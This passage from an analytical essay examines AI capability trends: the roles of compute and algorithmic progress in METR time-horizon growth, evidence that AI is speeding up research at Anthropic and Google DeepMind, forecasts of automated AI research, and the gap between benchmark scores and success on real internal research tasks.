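| Compute for training the leading models | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Spending on compute | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3-fold | 2.6 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 10 months |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, 2025 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

Spending grew 3.7-fold and computation per dollar grew 1.3-fold, which together give 4.8-fold growth, close to the measured growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for only about a sixth of that. Kurzweil's argument relies on hardware getting cheaper, but most of the recent growth in compute came from companies spending more.

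Algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute developers need for the same result, is the least certain figure in the table. One estimate Tadepalli uses, based on the falling price of running models, is 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that help equally at any scale, is 1.1-fold. The study behind the lower figure accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Much of the apparent progress in software may therefore depend on growing compute.

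### What more compute buys

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate METR's time horizon, h, to compute:

log h = constant + γ × log(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier that accounts for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. The product A × C is called effective compute, and γ determines how much the time horizon increases with it.

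To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their training methods, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The points lay close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with γ about 0.45. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores and the line flattened slightly at the top.

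The table shows what their relation implies for a system that starts with a one-hour time horizon.

| Effective compute | Time horizon | Doublings of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 1.5 |
| 100 | 8.1 hours | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 23 hours | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 doublings. On an index that counts doublings, capability therefore rises with the logarithm of compute, and exponential growth in compute produces a straight line over time. Each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before. Going from 1 unit to 2 adds 0.45 doublings, while going from 10 to 11 adds only 0.06.

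Whitfill and colleagues then worked backward from METR's trend to see how much algorithms had contributed. They estimated that algorithms had multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year. Tadepalli combined this with the 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute to find software's share of the growth in time horizons. In natural logarithms, the two rates are 1.27 and 1.50:

1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) ≈ 46%

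The estimate for algorithms has an uncertainty range of 31% to 71%. A separate calculation using a capability index instead of time horizons puts software's share at 52%.

These figures describe the older trend, in which the time horizon doubled about every seven months. With γ at 0.45, the recent tenfold growth per year would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold, software would have to supply the remaining factor of 35, which seems too high for ordinary gains in efficiency. Reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, may have raised time horizons in a way the older relation doesn't capture.

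### If compute growth halves

Suppose compute growth slows from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If software kept improving at its old pace, the time horizon would still grow at 73% of its earlier rate, because compute accounts for only 54% of that growth.

But researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute for experiments, so halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. In a version where the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing, growth in the time horizon still falls by about 45%.

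The next table applies these cases to both of METR's trends. It shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours).

| Case | If it had been doubling every 7 months | If it had been doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth continues | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute growth halves, software unaffected | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
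| Compute growth halves, researchers keep increasing | 6.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Compute growth halves, software slows equally | 6.6 years | 3.4 years |

The last column assumes that compute and software contribute to the faster trend in the same proportions as before, which nobody has established. Growth remains exponential in every case, but with a longer doubling time. A plateau would require a much larger slowdown.

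### When AI speeds up AI research

Better AI can help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better AI. Whether this feedback loop sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli expresses this as a rate of return, r, which is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research doubles.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If r is 0.5, total research must quadruple for efficiency to double. Each doubling then requires four times as much work as the last, but AI does the work only twice as fast, so the doubling takes twice as long. In general, ignoring duplicated effort, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

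| Return, r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | slows down |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | exponential |
| 1.07 | 12 months | 11.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | slightly superexponential |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | strongly superexponential |

With a return below 1, progress can still be exponential as long as companies keep adding compute and researchers exponentially. If those inputs stop growing, progress slows toward something like a plateau. With a return above 1, progress can accelerate even when the inputs are fixed.

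Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That interval includes values that correspond to every kind of growth in the table.

Tasks that still need people can also slow the loop. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would become only ten times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, AI must therefore become more efficient at the tasks it already does and must also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The return for this second condition is higher, about 3.45, but its interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of runaway progress, because the data are too weak and come from the past.

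This model leaves out compute for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that only compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a self-sustaining loop. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In a study Tadepalli cites, Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of measuring compute. When they counted all research compute, extra labor could easily make up for a shortage of it. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, labor could not replace compute at all.

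### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

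METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which shows a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

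Mowshowitz notes that, judging by public models alone, progress could look steady except for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the speed-up was not caused by faster growth in training compute. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If METR is right, this counts against a model in which progress can speed up only when compute growth does.

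Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for its assessments. METR therefore had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate, but readers have to trust its judgment on how much of the acceleration came from AI, the most important question.

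Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

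### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the speed of progress requires AI to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

- Algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. For total growth to double while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
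- Finding new algorithms takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, researchers need a still larger boost to keep up the new pace, perhaps about tenfold.

Tadepalli's 46% share for software gives a similar result for Cotra's first step. Software's contribution would have to rise 3.2-fold, from 0.46 to 1.46 units.

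Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. It roughly matches informal reports by Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold boost, but people are poor judges of such boosts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

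In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research had become automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model scored above the trend,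 which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also reports that it helped speed up the launch schedule.

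The two statements can both be true. AI may do a large share of the work that keeps progress on trend without raising the growth rate, especially if new ideas are getting harder to find. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can divide the same improvement among more models. AI may also have begun to make a larger difference after the October report, or the language of an executive's interview may simply have been more enthusiastic than that of a safety assessment. The remark doesn't include a rate to compare with the index.

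Anthropic and Google DeepMind may really differ in how much AI helps them. They also use different indexes, and neither has published enough data for others to calculate both companies' progress the same way. Until they do, Anthropic's acceleration is evidence that AI can speed up research at a leading company, but only weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

### The forecast of acceleration

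The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave Anthropic's acceleration much more weight. In the November update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest saw only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

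Their main evidence is their estimate that AI already makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If AI that assists researchers can speed up progress this much, AI that replaces them should speed it up much more, and each improvement would help bring about the next. Cotra similarly extrapolates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could arrive within a year.

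*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how uneven such growth could be. Its model uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and better AI makes research up to ten times as productive. The first half of the advance takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These numbers are assumptions, but they show why someone watching only the first year might expect much slower progress.

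The forecast's weakest point is that it depends on one company over one year. Tadepalli's estimate of the return on efficiency is so close to 1 that the speed-up could be either the start of a self-sustaining loop or a one-time gain from coding agents. Still, the speed-up surprised others besides the forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

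### Where growth could slow

Money is the clearest limit on the growth of compute. If spending keeps growing 3.7-fold a year, a company that spends $10 billion this year will need about $1.9 trillion in four years. Revenue has kept up so far. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. This effect will end once Anthropic makes up most of the total.

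Companies also have to turn the money into chips, data centers and electricity. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year and computation per unit of energy improved only as fast as computation per dollar, electricity use would grow about 3.5-fold a year, or 12-fold in two years. Better chips or longer training runs could reduce the need for new power plants, but the gains would have to come very quickly to offset growth of that size. Whitfill and colleagues cite an argument by Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI that growth in compute will slow because larger projects take longer to complete.

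OpenAI's own spending projections, reported in 2025, implied that its compute would grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, this slowdown delayed a month-long time horizon at 50% reliability by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. The model's dates are probably too late, because at the current pace AI would reach month-long tasks in 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then mainly affect later doublings.

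Some of the recent growth may also be impossible to repeat. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold annual growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. If that share rises from 1% to 50% over two years while total compute grows 4.5-fold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows about 1,000-fold, or 32-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth in reinforcement learning compute has to fall back to that of total compute. METR's measurements did not show the slowdown by November 2026, but the predicted period extends through 2027.

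Ideas can run out in a similar way. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If later improvements take much more research, AI could make researchers ten times as fast without speeding up overall progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

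Companies or governments could also slow AI progress on purpose. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors to its competitors, so a lasting slowdown would probably require an agreement or a law, which the fitted curves can't predict.

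## Whether the trend holds in real work

METR's trend comes from self-contained tasks that a program can score, but most jobs include many other kinds of tasks. AI could be far worse at those tasks than at METR's and still be improving equally fast at both. People who doubt the trend often conflate the claim that AI is less capable at ordinary work with the claim that it is improving more slowly there.

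### Messier tasks and other fields

METR's own research supports the claim that AI agents are less capable in real work. METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and seldom produces results that a program can score.

METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic scoring. An automatic test can check whether code gives the right results, but usually not whether a colleague could understand and maintain it. A high test score can therefore overstate how much finished work an employer would get.

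METR has also estimated time horizons outside software and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects the time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two fields differ by a factor of 1,000, AI might handle 40-hour tasks in one but only tasks of about two and a half minutes in the other. These results are good evidence that ability can be much lower in a field without growing more slowly. But researchers can only estimate a time horizon where they can define success, so the estimates probably leave out the work for which success is hardest to define.

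### Tasks that need judgment

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that AI's abilities are uneven. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR developed with Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. They can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. The report also found that agents are significantly weaker at challenges that require strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

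One likely reason is how companies train these systems. An agent copying a program can repeatedly compare its version with the original, and reinforcement learning works well with such a clear signal. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as it does when a scientist chooses a research direction.

METR's November update included tasks of this sort. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

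The designs had still improved. METR rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," whereas a year earlier the models were "clearly below the bar." A count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and shown no progress, because quality can rise for a long time before anyone gets a usable result, as it did in protein structure prediction before 2020. But two verbal ratings can't show how fast quality is growing either, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

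### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe agents doing real work because their own researchers use them all day. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of help. Over the last six months of data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting only unassisted successes would cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half.

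OpenAI published a follow-up in November that counts tasks agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than you would expect from METR's results. If success falls with task length as steeply as in the earlier example (β = 0.7), a system with a 40-hour time horizon should complete about 88% of four- to eight-hour tasks.

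The improvement since March is harder to interpret because the mix of tasks changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Or they may have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. The September post found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over time.

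Agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training).

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks, since an agent may succeed at some multi-day tasks and fail at many that take an afternoon.

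An unreliable agent can still be very useful if rerunning it is cheap and its failures are easy to spot. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. Other interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop." They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

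### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares 80% time horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates based on benchmarks. He gets the benchmark estimates by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the same models, these estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

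He also argues that the gap is widening. By his estimate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. His benchmark estimate for the most capable models on September 1 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply the following internal time horizons:

- OpenAI: 26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes
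- Google: 26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes

A figure as low as 12 minutes is consistent with agents completing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. Putting OpenAI's October percentages into METR's formula, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

The gap therefore depends on the success rate. At 50%, METR's 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The difference is larger at 80% because success on OpenAI's tasks falls slowly as they get longer. Agents complete a fair number of the long tasks but also fail many short ones, so someone who needs reliable results can only use them for very short tasks.

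### A delay or a slower trend

When ability grows exponentially, even a large gap may amount to a fairly short delay. Suppose the benchmark time horizon doubles every four months and is 30 times as long as the one for real work. Then the benchmark time horizon was at the present real-work level 4.9 doublings ago:

log2 30 × 4 months = 4.9 × 4 months ≈ 20 months

The table starts from a benchmark time horizon of six hours and a real-world one of 12 minutes, a 30-fold gap. If the gap stays at 30-fold, real-world ability grows at the same rate as benchmark ability and stays 20 months behind. If real-world ability doubles only every eight months, the delay gets longer.

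| Year | Benchmark time horizon | Real work, doubling every 4 months | Real work, doubling every 8 months | Gap and delay in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 hours | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 30-fold, 20 months |
| 1 | 48 hours | 1.6 hours | 34 minutes | 85-fold, 26 months |
| 2 | 384 hours | 13 hours | 1.6 hours | 240-fold, 32 months |
| 3 | 3,072 hours | 102 hours | 4.5 hours | 679-fold, 38 months |

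After three years, AI can do real tasks of two and a half working weeks if the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant, but only half-day tasks if it widens. Growth is exponential in both columns for real work, so a widening gap would mean that the benchmarks overstate the growth rate, but not that growth has stopped being exponential.

Naam's 33-fold gap is therefore not evidence of slower growth by itself. The claim that growth is slower depends on his comparison over time, which covers four months. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, benchmark ability would have doubled only about once in that period. A change in the tasks that researchers delegate could easily outweigh one doubling.

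### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections to his own argument, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Converting its scores into hours adds uncertainty, especially for models beyond the range of METR's tasks.

METR's direct measurement gives a rough check on the 33-fold gap. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 7.3 hours, which is 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So the 33-fold gap doesn't seem to be an artifact of the ECI. The 133-fold gap is much less certain, because it relies on a benchmark estimate nearly four times as long as 7.3 hours. It also compares the best models from any company with the work of agents at one company, so setting it beside the 33-fold figure doesn't show that the gap has widened.

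Another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, can't explain the 33-fold gap, because Naam compares how OpenAI's models do on benchmarks with how they do at work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, Anthropic would have to be about 18 months ahead to have a real-work time horizon 33 times OpenAI's, and public benchmarks don't show a lead that large.

Anthropic's lead could still affect the growth rate. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, outsiders can't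 tell whether real-world ability is growing faster at Anthropic.

The objection that some internal tasks are impossible is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug in a system it can't access, or to make an idea work that turns out to be wrong. METR mostly avoids this problem because people have completed most of its tasks. If 20% of a company's tasks are impossible, no agent can succeed at more than 80% of them, so its measured 80% time horizon will stay near zero however capable it becomes.

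The next table applies METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates for March and October, after removing different shares of impossible tasks.

| Impossible tasks | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | 80% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 60 minutes to 3.0 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |
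| 20% | 72 minutes to 4.1 hours | 3.9 months | 19 to 44 minutes | 6 months |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, the October 80% time horizon is 2.7 times as long as if none are, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. So impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. They affect the growth rate even more. As agents get better, impossible tasks make up more of their remaining failures, so measured reliability levels off even if ability keeps growing. This could explain most of the slow growth in the top row.

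These doubling times are rough. Each time horizon comes from two success rates, and the 80% time horizons are extrapolated far below two hours, the task length where OpenAI's figures start. The 50% time horizons need much less extrapolation, and they grew at nearly the pace of METR's trend in all three rows. The October figures may also partly reflect researchers choosing tasks better, which would make the true growth slower.

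Much of the 33-fold gap, though not its growth, could also come from measuring human time differently. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take someone who knows the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might be a two-hour task on METR's scale, because METR's engineers were ten times faster than its contractors. This would hardly change the doubling time, just as ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's human times hardly change it.

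### Growth on work that is hard to check

If benchmarks exaggerate the growth rate, it is probably because companies have focused on tasks they can score. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. His best example is a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, in which experts and AI models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models' scores have moved steadily closer to the experts' for three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models' scores will match the experts' in the first half of 2028.

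In another benchmark, models design experiments to improve an AI system, and those with better research judgment get the same result with less computation. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. On a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

These examples make it unlikely that AI is improving only at mathematics and coding, but they are weaker evidence that it is improving equally fast everywhere. We can't calculate a growth factor for a rise from 0% to 16%, because the starting point is zero. All the tests also require someone to define a good answer, so they leave out work where experts can't agree on one. Todd himself thinks that research judgment, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

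He estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. At a doubling time of four months, two years is six doublings, or a 64-fold gap. That is larger than the gap Naam found for matched models, so the two hardly disagree about how much worse AI is at real work. They disagree about whether its performance on real work will reach today's benchmark level in about two years or fall further behind the benchmarks. Companies could help settle this by having each new model attempt, without help, the same sample of real tasks that people have already completed.
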